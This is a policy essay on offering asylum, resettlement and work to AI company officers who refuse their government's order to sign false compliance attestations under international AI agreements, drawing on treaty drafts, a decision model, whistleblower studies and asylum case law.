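# Asylum, resettlement and jobs for AI company officers who refuse a state order to sign a false compliance statement

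## The problem of the forced signature and the proposals to offer a way out

Governments that agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need to know what AI companies in the other countries were doing. They would learn much of this from declarations, in which a company reports, for instance, how many AI chips it holds and which models it has trained on them. A verifier (a foreign government or an international body) compares the declarations with other evidence. In an attestation, a named officer of the company, the signer, states in writing that the declarations are true and is personally responsible if they are false.

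The arrangement has a problem when the signer's own government is breaking the agreement, because that government can order the officer to sign a statement that both know to be false. One possible remedy is an exit guarantee, in which another country promises, before the officer receives any such order, to admit the officer and the officer's family and to provide for their safety, income or work. No government has yet made an AI officer such a promise. The evidence on whether it would help comes mostly from Soviet-era defectors and weapons scientists, and the closest thing to a design is a small group of AI treaty proposals that would give asylum to whistleblowers.

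### What the signature is for

Company law has long required officers to certify some company statements personally. Under the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and an officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to twenty years in prison. Much of the effect comes before anyone signs, because an officer who expects to answer for a document asks subordinates awkward questions about it and keeps the replies, and so cannot plead ignorance later.

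The useful signers at an AI developer would be the people who would inevitably know if the statement were false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies three groups of staff who would have information about a false declaration: the researchers and engineers who did the work, the specialists who tricked the monitoring equipment, and the officials, including senior executives, who ordered or coordinated the violation. Signers would come from the last group. They would be the chief executive, the head of research, who approves large training runs, and the head of infrastructure, who knows where the chips are. A general counsel would be a poorer choice, because lawyers mostly know what colleagues have told them.

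Executives may also become more important as witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, each a potential witness. The researchers expect automation to reduce the number of engineers, while some people remain as leaders.

All of this depends on a prosecutor who is willing to charge the officer with lying. When the state has ordered the violation, prosecutors work for the government that wanted the lie, and the penalty falls on refusing to sign rather than on signing falsely. The remaining deterrents are weak: sanctions by other countries, the chance that a later government reopens the matter, and conscience. Designers of an agreement cannot dismiss this case as rare. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat well-resourced states as the main threat to any such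 agreement, because they expect states to be involved in the major AI projects.

A signature that an officer could not have refused to give is also worthless as evidence. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and the agreement requires five officers to sign. If none of them can refuse, the verifier receives five signatures whether or not the state is cheating, and the estimate stays at 10%. Now suppose each officer would always sign a true statement but would have a 20% chance of refusing to sign a lie, independently of the others. All five would then sign a lie only about 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), and receiving all five signatures would lower the estimate to about 3.5%. The assumption of independence is generous, because a government that plans to cheat will pick loyal officers and threaten them all in the same way. Still, a guarantee that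 made refusal somewhat more likely would give the verifier more reason to believe the signatures, and it could do so even if no officer ever left the country.

### Sign, refuse, leave or report

An officer who receives the order can sign the false statement. The verifier then holds a signed false declaration, and the officer keeps their job and liberty, at least while the government that gave the order stays in power. Signing also makes the officer an accomplice, so recanting later is more dangerous.

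Refusing to sign and staying in the country may be the most principled course, but the verifier may learn nothing from it. The state can dismiss the officer, appoint someone who will sign, and have every signature by the deadline. For the verifier to learn of the refusal, the agreement would have to either name the signers in advance and require the company to explain every replacement, or give the verifier the right to interview anyone who has left the post.

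If an officer refuses to sign and leaves the country, the verifier can see that the signature is missing and, if the officer is willing to talk, gains a witness whom the state can no longer easily silence. An exit guarantee is meant to make this option possible. It is also the option in which the officer loses a career, a home and perhaps contact with relatives, and the state can block it with an exit ban.

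The officer's remaining option is to sign and report in secret. The officer then keeps the post and its access, and the state does not know there is anything to punish. This requires a secure way to report. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for private communication do not protect someone whom the state films or whose computer it has compromised. They propose instead that the company regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier has physically secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody gives themselves away by staying to talk.

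The fullest draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is weaker on this point. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, provides for confidential and optionally anonymous reporting channels. But it would also let a researcher's home state oversee the verifiers' interviews to guard against misconduct, and a researcher is unlikely to expose a government's lie in front of its representative. An alternative version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an international agency conduct the interviews, and its Article IX does not provide for a home-state observer.

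### Whether any law already requires such a signature

As of late 2026, none of the main laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, requires a named officer to sign personally for the company's compliance. Three American states have passed laws on these developers, and only California's is fully in force.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to misstate their compliance with it. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a summary of the statute, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply to the developer. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments to the bill that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier bill,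 SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The *Large frontier developer disclosure* provision of New York's General Business Law requires a developer to file a statement naming its owners and three points of contact, and the state can fine the company $1,000 a day for leaving false information uncorrected. The statute lets a state office decide the form of the filing, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has already opened registration. The form could therefore still require an officer's attestation without a new law.

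Illinois does require a personal signature, but from an outside auditor. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the lead auditor signs to certify the results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer is again the one fined for its own false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

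The European Union's AI Act comes closest. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must draw up a declaration of conformity with the name, function and signature of the person who signs on its behalf. That duty applies to particular products. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, the ones relevant to frontier developers, don't require an equivalent form.

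Even if the American statutes required an officer's signature, they would be poorly suited to a state-ordered lie because they target companies that mislead the government. The Illinois General Assembly excluded "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Protections for employees are similarly limited. New York's law has no such protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report dangers, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel that sends quarterly summaries to officers and directors. But an officer ordered to sign would be receiving those summaries, and would fear retaliation from a state official rather than an employer.

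### What the AI proposals offer

Several writers on AI treaties recognise that informants may need protection from their own governments. They usually propose a whistleblower programme, which *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) defines as a central office that receives and investigates tips and rewards or protects the people who bring them. According to that study, an international programme could deter cheating on an AI agreement by making discovery more likely.

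The MIRI draft goes furthest. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above a hundredth of that. Paragraph 2 of its Article X covers "Covered Whistleblowers", people such as employees, contractors and public officials who in good faith give the coalition or a member state credible information about a violation. The listed violations include "falsification of declarations", and a compelled false attestation would be one. Member states may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison these whistleblowers or restrict their movement. They must also "offer asylum or humanitarian protection to Covered Whistleblowers and their families", issue safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. The website version of *Article X* has the same clause but uses "shall offer", the binding language of treaties,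 instead of "offer".

Scher and colleagues added these provisions because, they observe, nothing in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection agreements protects an informant whose own government retaliates. Under their proposal, mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement, and an Executive Council could call for sanctions in response. However, the council's first members would be the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers and are therefore the most likely to give the orders.

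The asylum clause also leaves out housing, income and work, covering only admission and the journey. The commentary raises the possibility of paying whistleblowers, but with some reservations, because other governments might see it as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". As written, the clause would not cover an officer who refuses to sign but passes on no information.

Scher and Thiergart had put the idea more briefly a year earlier. In their catalogue of verification methods, they write that countries would protect whistleblowers who report violations, "e.g., with asylum guarantees", and would give them reporting channels that withstand intense state surveillance. They rate the feasibility of whistleblower programmes as high and the preparation time as under a year. The rating mostly reflects that such programmes need no new technology. It covers the programmes as a whole,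 with asylum as one example of protection, and the entire analysis assumes governments already committed to making an agreement work. It therefore does not establish whether a country would admit another power's AI executives and keep its word to them for decades.

Baker and colleagues list asylum or refugee status as one possible incentive, alongside training, hiring practices, a safety-minded culture and financial rewards. They are unsure that all of these together would be enough against a state that made a serious effort to divide up knowledge of the violation and staff the work with loyal people. That doubt applies more to signers than to engineers. A government need not test the loyalty of most engineers, because it can keep them ignorant of what their work is for. The officer who must sign is harder to keep ignorant, so the government will choose that person carefully.

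All three proposals were written for people who report, not for officers who refuse to sign. An officer may refuse to sign without wanting to give a foreign government anything, out of patriotism or fear for relatives, or because the details are state secrets, while another may report for years and still sign everything. A guarantee for signers would have to apply to the refusal itself, and no one has yet drafted one.

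Its drafters could work from two historical models, both of which appear in the MIRI commentary. One is to resettle people abroad. The CIA Act of 1949 let the United States admit up to a hundred defectors a year, with their immediate families, when the national interest called for it, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology. The other model, usually called redirection, is to pay people to do civilian work where they are. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did this for Soviet nuclear researchers so that they would have no reason to sell their skills elsewhere. Resettlement assumes a break with the home state, but redirection needs that state's consent, which an officer who has just defied it is unlikely to get.

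## What an exit offer has to outweigh for the person asked to sign

An exit guarantee changes an officer's decision only if leaving looks better to them than signing. A simple model of this comparison helps show which parts of an offer matter most, and whether a more generous promise can make up for a dangerous journey. It won't predict what a real person does under threat.

### A model of the choice

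Take the officer's life before the order as zero, so that a negative number means a worse life than that one. The comparison needs seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the officer and the family get out of the country.
- q is the chance that the receiving state, the country that admits them, keeps its promise.
- R is the value of life abroad if it keeps the promise.
- B is the value of life abroad if it breaks the promise.
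- P is the size of the punishment if the officer's own state stops them.
- M is what it is worth to the officer not to have lied.
- L is the penalty the officer expects to suffer later for signing, scaled down for the chance that it never comes.

Leaving beats signing when

p[qR + (1 − q)B] − (1 − p)P + M > −L

The bracketed expression is the average value of life abroad. The officer gets abroad with probability p and goes to prison with probability 1 − p. M counts in full because the officer has refused to lie whether or not the escape works.

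These numbers are invented. Let R be −20, since a person loses a career, a language and most of their friends even when the promise is kept. Let B be −60, P 100, M 30 and L only 5, since a later penalty is unlikely. If q is 0.8, life abroad is worth −28 on average. With an even chance of getting out, leaving scores −34 (−14 for life abroad, −50 for the risk of punishment and +30 for not lying), while signing scores −5. At a 90% chance of getting out, leaving scores −5.2, still slightly worse than signing.

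| Chance of getting out | Leaving, if q = 0.5 | Leaving, if q = 0.8 | Leaving, if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −40 | −34 | −30 |
| 70% | −28 | −19.6 | −14 |
| 90% | −16 | −5.2 | +2 |
| 100% | −10 | +2 | +10 |

Signing scores −5 in every case. Setting the two sides of the formula equal shows that the officer is indifferent between signing and refusing when the chance of escape is (P − M − L) divided by (P + the average value of life abroad). For q = 0.8, that is 65/72, or about 90%. If the promise is perfectly reliable, the required chance falls to 81%.

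### What follows for the design of a guarantee

On these numbers, getting people out matters more than keeping the promises made to them. Raising the chance of escape (p) by ten percentage points is worth 7.2 points to the officer when the reliability of the promise (q) is 0.8. Raising q by ten percentage points is worth 2 points if p is 0.5 and 3.6 if p is 0.9. Even a perfectly reliable promise adds only 4 points when p is 0.5, which leaves the officer 25 points short of choosing to leave. A government with a limited budget should therefore probably spend first on routes, documents and the family's travel. It should also consider where the officer and family are when the order arrives, because an officer already abroad with the family has a p of 1 and would leave at q = 0.8.

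The receiving state's promise still matters, though. If the officer thinks the state is less than 62.5% likely to keep it, even a certain escape is not enough. The officer has to estimate both the chance of escape and the chance that the promise will be kept, in a hurry and probably from rumours about earlier cases. A government's full intention to keep its promise doesn't help if the officer expects the promise to be broken.

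A more generous offer does little to make up for a dangerous exit. Each point added to R counts only if the family gets out and the promise holds, so at even odds of getting out and q = 0.8, it is worth 0.4 of a point. To close the gap through generosity alone, R would have to rise from −20 to above 52.5, a life abroad far better than the one the officer had before the order. That might be conceivable for an engineer on an ordinary salary, but less so for the chief executive of a leading AI developer, who is likely to be rich already.

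Very large offers could also do harm. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a formal economic model in which managers share information about defects with their staff when rewards for reporting are moderate, but restrict it when rewards grow large because they expect employees to report problems instead of fixing them. The result is theoretical and has no field data behind it. Applied to compliance statements, it suggests that a very generous guarantee would give a cheating state more reason to keep its officers ignorant, so that they sign false statements in good faith and never need the guarantee.

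Raising L, the later penalty for signing, shifts the comparison by the full increase in expected penalty, because neither p nor q reduces it. But the officers would have signed under threat, and many courts and publics would hesitate to punish them. The penalty would also give anyone who had signed once a strong reason to keep the secret. Letting it lapse if the officer told the verifier within some period would avoid this second problem.

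The formula favors leaving by assuming that an officer stopped at the border still keeps the 30 points for not having lied (M). If the state can force a captured officer to sign, the officer keeps those points only if the escape succeeds, and leaving scores −49 with a 50% chance of escape and −8.2 with a 90% chance. The formula also treats all failures alike. An officer who gets out but whose spouse or child does not would count as stopped, and might consider that outcome worse than prison.

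### Which officers a guarantee could move

The answer depends heavily on M. An officer who doesn't mind lying at all would sign even if escape were certain and the promise perfect, because −20 is worse than −5. An officer whose M is above 95 would refuse even without foreign help and take the full punishment at home. The guarantee changes the decision only for officers in between. With q at 0.8 and an even chance of escape, it changes the decision for those whose M is between 59 and 95. At a 90% chance of escape, the range widens to between about 30 and 95, so safer routes also lead officers with more ordinary consciences to refuse.

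The severity of the state's punishment for refusing and staying also matters. If the state only dismisses the officer, a loss of perhaps 30 points, refusing and staying scores zero, which is better than signing. For the officer with an M of 30, the guarantee matters only if the punishment for refusing exceeds 35 points.

Economists have measured something like M in laboratories, and it is larger than their theories used to assume. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. Typically a subject rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one, so lying is profitable and nobody can prove it. On average the subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, even when the experimenters raised the stakes 500-fold. However, the sums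 were small compared with a career's earnings, and nobody threatened the subjects' families.

People also differ widely around these averages. *Preferences for Truthfulness* (Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, 2013) found that people traded honesty against its cost at rates that varied from person to person. They did not divide into an economic type, who cares only about consequences, and an ethical type, who cares only about acting rightly. This supports treating M as a number rather than a yes-or-no trait. The 261 subjects were undergraduates at the University of Zurich with a median age of 23, whose situation is very different from that of executives under orders.

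A state that picks loyal officers will therefore tend to get people with a low M, below the range that a guarantee can reach. Officers' reasons for honesty also matter. Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig have built a test that separates wanting to be honest from wanting to look honest and sorts individuals by type. An officer who mainly wants to look honest has little reason to refuse a lie that will stay hidden, but more reason if the verifier seems likely to expose it.

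### Signing and reporting in secret

An officer who can sign the statement and secretly tell the verifier that it is false has a much better option than the two in the formula. Suppose that telling the verifier restores 20 of the 30 points lost by lying, that the verifier has promised not to penalise the signature, and that the state has a 10% chance of finding out. Secret reporting then scores +10 (20 minus 10% of the 100 points lost if caught), which equals the best figure in the table without anyone having to relocate. It remains better than signing alone until the chance of discovery reaches 25%, or 12.5% if the state punishes secret reporting twice as harshly as attempted flight.

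Those risks accumulate, so a 10% chance of discovery each year becomes a 41% chance over five years of attestations. Staff at AI companies already face a similar risk. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In one, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had compared news stories based on leaks with this material to identify employees who could have been the source. A state would have the same tools and the officer's phone records.

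An exit guarantee can serve as insurance for an officer who signs the false statement but secretly reports it to the verifier. The officer can stay at the company after the order comes and leave when suspicion begins to grow, which gives the verifier an inside source until then. This would work only if the guarantee still covered someone who had already signed false statements, perhaps several times.

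### What whistleblowers' records add

The most relevant data on whistleblowers' motives and losses outside the laboratory come from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and nearly three-quarters took place in the United States. Many of the results are ranges because the sources left gaps.

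The people in the sample are fairly similar to those who would be asked to sign. Their average age was 45, at least a third were executives, and between 20% and 33% had been complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. At least 87% had some moral motive, at least a third also bore a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. The last figure probably understates how much money can motivate people, because only four of the thirty reported through a legal process that could have paid them.

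Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the people in the sample. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57%, made little difference to 23–40%, and helped 17–30%. These harms are serious, but few are nearly as severe as what P represents in the model. The closest parallels may be Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked American government secrets anonymously. Of the four anonymous sources in the sample, only these two had their identities uncovered by others, and both went to prison.

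Beri and Baker also looked for what had held people back before they reported. Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. An exit guarantee addresses only the fear of retaliation. An officer who expects the verifier to ignore the evidence, because confronting the cheating state would be awkward, has less reason to give up a career by refusing. Such an officer's M is smaller in the model, because most people place less value on a refusal that changes nothing than on one that stops a violation.

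The sample is seriously biased, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because it includes only people who came forward, and only those whose reports succeeded and became well known. It therefore can't show how common a strong conscience is among officers. For example, if 1,000 officers knew of a violation, 100 of them might have a strong moral objection. If one in five of those 100 reported it, and one in 300 of the other 900 did, there would be 23 whistleblowers. Twenty of them, or 87%, would have moral motives, even though 90% of the officers had no strong moral objection. The figures on fear are also biased, since they come from people who overcame it. Beri and Baker gathered some information on colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse to release.

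Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) provide better evidence that more people come forward when they have less to lose. They studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly, and found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. This is encouraging for the idea of reducing what officers lose by refusing, but the employees in the study were complaining to their own government about a private firm, and none of them had to move abroad.

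### Refusing a company and refusing a state

The best-known refusal to sign at an AI company came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, its exit agreement would have permanently barred him from criticising OpenAI or mentioning that the agreement existed. Departing employees who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo declined to sign, though he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said in TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* that he was deeply worried about the risks of more capable AI systems, and he wanted to remain free to speak about the company.

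Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end. The news site Vox published the terms on May 17, OpenAI contacted him within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. The case is informative because Kokotajlo had decided earlier, when he believed the money was gone. He now runs a research organisation, the AI Futures Project.

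The same case also suggests how rare such people are. More than 500 former employees may have signed the agreement, according to an online post that AIWI cites. The comparison isn't exact, because promising to keep quiet is easier on the conscience than attesting to a falsehood. But the former employees had marketable skills and lived in a free country, and nearly all of them appear to have taken the money.

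In a more recent resignation, Jacob Coxon gave up less. He left Anthropic in 2026 over the dangers of AI, after four months at the company and two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up money made his warning more believable. A signer who leaves for a generous package abroad would be less believable, and the accused government would certainly point to the package.

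Refusing a state differs from what Kokotajlo and Coxon did in ways that affect the model. OpenAI could threaten Kokotajlo's savings, but it could not arrest him, stop him at an airport or question his parents. He stood to lose only money, so a donor could have replaced all of it. He could also turn to the press, and later a law professor represented him for free and senators wrote to the company. If an officer's own government orders the lie, it may also control the newspapers and the courts.

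The signature also served a different purpose. OpenAI wanted Kokotajlo's silence, which only he could provide, whereas a state that wants a false compliance statement signed can replace an officer who refuses.

Finding work afterwards is also difficult, and winning a legal case does not solve that. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, brought two legal cases and won both. He received about £10,000 in compensation and remains out of work, according to AIWI.

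### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that people who are unhappy with an organisation or a state can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. This distinction helps clarify what a guarantee would encourage. An officer who refuses to sign and stays in the country is using voice. One who leaves without telling anyone why is using exit, and one who leaves and then talks to the verifier is using both.

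Hirschman at first treated exit and voice mainly as rivals, because departures relieve pressure that would otherwise lead to protest. Leonard Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* gives the example of school officials, who may be glad when the parents who complain most move their children elsewhere. A cheating government might be just as glad to lose its most scrupulous executives. If the guarantee drew them abroad one by one and they said nothing, each company would end up with officers who sign whatever they receive. The verifier would then be worse off than before, unless companies had to explain every replacement.

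Exit can also strengthen voice. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) revisits the question through East Germany in 1989, when large numbers of people fled to the West while others protested in the main cities, and the two movements together brought down the regime. An officer's departure could similarly make colleagues more willing to refuse to sign, if they hear about it.

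The possibility of exit is sometimes enough to restrain a government. Schoppa describes a formal model by other political scientists that uses Sweden's Wallenberg family as its example. The family controlled 40% of the country's stock market, and governments kept taxes on invested capital low because they knew it could take its money abroad. The family never had to leave, or even to complain. A government that needed one particular officer's signature might likewise decide not to give the order if that officer could leave, but most officers are much easier to replace than the Wallenbergs.

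Schoppa argues that people with no way out can be powerful too, because they have to organise. Five signers who cannot leave the country might agree to refuse together, and replacing all five in the week before a deadline would be hard to hide. If only one held a foreign guarantee, the others would have reason to wonder whether that person would still be there when the police came. Offering the same terms to every signer at a company would at least avoid dividing them.

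## Deciding who qualifies and giving them a legal right to enter

A government that wanted to offer every signer the same terms would have to write down what an officer must do to qualify for them. An officer who misreads those terms could refuse an order and then find that no country has promised to take them in.

### What should set off the guarantee

The asylum clause in the draft AI treaty does not cover an officer who refuses to sign without reporting the order. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is otherwise broad. It extends to suppliers, to relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk, and to information about violations that someone has only attempted or planned. An officer could therefore probably qualify by telling the verifier that someone had ordered them to sign a declaration they believed to be false. But Article X does not specify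 who decides whether the information is credible, so each member state could decide for itself after the officer had arrived.

The simplest alternative is to let the refusal itself trigger the guarantee. The agreement names the signers and the deadline, so anyone can check whether a signature is missing, and the officer doesn't have to reveal any secrets. Refusing is also the least risky course at home, because an officer who declines to sign can plead illness or doubts about the figures. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, already recommends protecting employees who refuse an order to break a law or regulation, as well as those who report one.

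False claims are easy to make. An executive who wants to emigrate, or who has fallen out with the board, can refuse to sign an accurate statement. A rival government could also pay an executive to do this, to cast suspicion on the executive's country. Abuse is limited because only a named signer can make a claim, and only by giving up a senior job.

If the guarantee also required officers to state their reasons, false claims would be somewhat harder to make. An officer would have to say which declaration was wrong and who gave the order, and the verifier could compare the answer with what it knows about chips and training runs. The requirement would also put honest officers at greater risk. A refusal to sign may look like caution, but telling a foreign body that the government is cheating is an accusation, which many states would prosecute as a disclosure of secrets.

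Requiring officers to bring documents or data would put them at still greater risk. They would have to copy the material while still at work, under whatever monitoring a cheating state has put in place, and a search at the airport could turn a resignation into an espionage case. Officers who received the order by word of mouth would have nothing to bring. The requirement also would not stop false claims, because a government that wants to mislead a verifier can forge documents more easily than an officer can steal them.

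Requiring documents can reduce false claims but also exclude genuine refusers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hundred officers sign each year and governments order two of them to lie. With a guarantee in place, one of the two refuses. If 1% of the other 98 also refuse, for reasons of their own, the verifier sees about two refusals a year, about half of them genuine. Now suppose the guarantee requires documents, which only one genuine refuser in five can get out, and the requirement cuts false claims by 90%. Two-thirds of the claims are then genuine, but four out of five genuine refusers get nothing, and officers who foresee this will sign the false statement.

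A 50% chance that a refusal is genuine is enough to justify admitting a family and asking for an inspection, but far too low to justify sanctions. The decision to admit the officer should therefore be separate from any finding against the officer's government. Beri and Baker argue in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* that a well-run office can tolerate many useless reports. The American securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. False reports do harm when they succeed, because a company that expects punishment whether or not it obeys the rules has less reason to obey them.

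Drafters could also split the requirements into two stages. Refusing to sign would be enough to get the officer and their family admitted temporarily. To gain permanent residence, the officer would have to give reasons for the refusal after arrival, when it is safer to do so. An officer who wished to protect state secrets could say that the declaration was false without saying how. Someone who never wants to give any reasons would still not qualify for permanent residence, but officers would have to do much less before the journey.

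Officers will sometimes be wrong about whether a declaration is false, and Ganz and Koch suggest protecting anyone whose belief was reasonable for a person of similar expertise in the same position. A cheating government may also dismiss a doubtful signer a month before the deadline, so that the signer never gets the chance to refuse. Their guide recommends presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a protected act is retaliation. A guarantee could adapt this by treating a signer who loses the post in the 90 days before a deadline as having refused, unless the company shows another reason. It would also need to cover the replacement from the day of appointment.

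### Whether ordinary refugee law would protect a refuser

Without a special guarantee, an officer who fled would have to ask for asylum like anyone else. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as a person outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. Political opinion best fits most of these officers, and American courts have ruled several times on whether refusing to take part in official wrongdoing counts as a political opinion.

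The most generous ruling is *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000), from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering the western United States. Dionesio Grava, a customs officer in the Philippines, exposed smuggling by his supervisors three times and testified against one of them. Someone then slashed his tyres, poisoned his dog and sent him a shirt with a black ribbon, a death threat. The judges held that exposing government corruption can be a political act, even without a party or a political theory, and that refusing to go along with corruption can also express a political opinion. The person must have opposed a governing institution, not just individuals whose corruption was out of the ordinary, and the retaliation must be more than personal revenge.

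A case much closer to a compelled attestation had the opposite outcome. Liri Marku, the applicant in the Sixth Circuit's *Marku v. Ashcroft* (2004), was chief finance officer of Albania's state tobacco company and also prepared the public accounts of its joint venture with a Greek firm. The venture had lost so much money that accurate accounts would have forced its dissolution. In January 1995 her superior, a deputy minister, told her to move the loss to the state company's books. She refused, and he laid a revolver on the desk. A week later his former chauffeur drove a car at hers and forced it off the road. Marku filed accurate accounts, told nobody in the government about the threats, and fled to the United States.

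The immigration judge believed Marku but still denied her asylum, and the appeals court upheld the decision. She had testified that she refused because she was afraid of going to jail. She had never denounced corruption, and nothing suggested that her superior thought her refusal was political. The court concluded that she "simply did not want to be personally involved in criminal activity". An AI officer who refuses out of ordinary professional honesty and does not speak out would be in much the same position. The officer would have one advantage, because the judges also gave weight to the commercial nature of Marku's company and of the disclosure rules, whereas a false statement under a treaty is plainly a state matter.

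The same court, the Sixth Circuit, was more sympathetic a year later in *Mece v. Gonzales* (2005). Mimi Meçe represented an Albanian opposition party at a polling station in 2000 and refused to sign the closing statement, which declared that the vote had followed the law. Two men dragged him outside and beat him, and he still would not sign. The judges found that any reasonable adjudicator would see political persecution. However, the police had also been beating Meçe for his party work for years, and they injured him most severely after he gave a speech against the election fraud.

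Congress made such claims harder to prove in 2005 by requiring applicants to show that a protected ground was "at least one central reason" for the persecution. In *Matter of N-M-* (2011), the Board of Immigration Appeals applied this test to a Colombian official who had refused to falsify statistics at a state health agency. Anonymous callers threatened to kill her and her son. An immigration judge granted her asylum, but the Board sent the case back because he had made no finding about what the callers thought of her. Retaliation alone does not show whether they saw her as a political opponent or merely as an obstacle to a money-making scheme.

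The Board told judges to consider whether the applicant did anything that others could see as expressing anticorruption beliefs, what evidence there is of the persecutor's motives, and how far the corruption reached into the regime. The last factor would favour an officer who refuses to sign, because the order comes from the government itself. Silence would count against the officer. Telling a superior why the statement was wrong would help, and may be enough in the western states covered by the Ninth Circuit. Courthouse News reports that the Ninth Circuit later ruled that a whistleblower named Perez-Ramirez did not have to go public or approach an outside agency. However, he had applied in 1997, before Congress tightened the law.

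The persecutor's motive is the weak point in a signer's claim, because a government can say that it punishes everyone who disobeys a lawful order or reveals a secret, whatever their opinions. The Convention Against Torture forbids sending anyone back to a country where they would likely be tortured, regardless of the torturer's motive. In the Colombian case, the Board told the judge to consider protection under the Convention. But the Convention protects only against torture, and under American law it gives family members no right to join the officer.

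These cases also took a very long time.

| Applicant | What the applicant did | Ruling | Time from arrival to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grava | Exposed smuggling by superiors | Sent back for reconsideration | Nearly 9 years |
| Marku | Refused to falsify accounts | Asylum denied | 9½ years |
| Meçe | Refused to sign a false election statement, and protested | Sent back to a new judge | About 4 years |
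| N-M- | Refused to falsify statistics | Sent back for more fact-finding | 7 years |

None of the four rulings was a final grant of asylum. An officer with a few days to answer an order could not rely much on asylum law, even with a strong case.

European Union law comes closer to a right to refuse. It treats punishment for refusing military service as persecution if the service would involve war crimes or similar acts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the conditions in which a third-country national* (2015) describes the case of Andre Shepherd, an American soldier stationed in Germany who left his unit after being ordered back to Iraq and sought asylum in August 2008. He had maintained helicopters and had not fought. The court accepted that support staff could rely on the rule, but Shepherd would have to show that refusing to serve was the only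 way he could avoid taking part in the alleged crimes. It also ruled that the social ostracism he might face at home was not a ground for asylum.

An AI officer could use the Shepherd ruling only as an analogy, because the rule covers military service and a false declaration about computing power is not a war crime. A civilian might also struggle to meet the "only way" condition, because a court might ask why they had not resigned before the deadline. The case is still relevant because Shepherd was American and had to overcome a presumption that his punishment would be proportionate. If the United States gave the order, the officer would probably flee to an allied democracy, whose officials would have to find that American punishment amounted to persecution.

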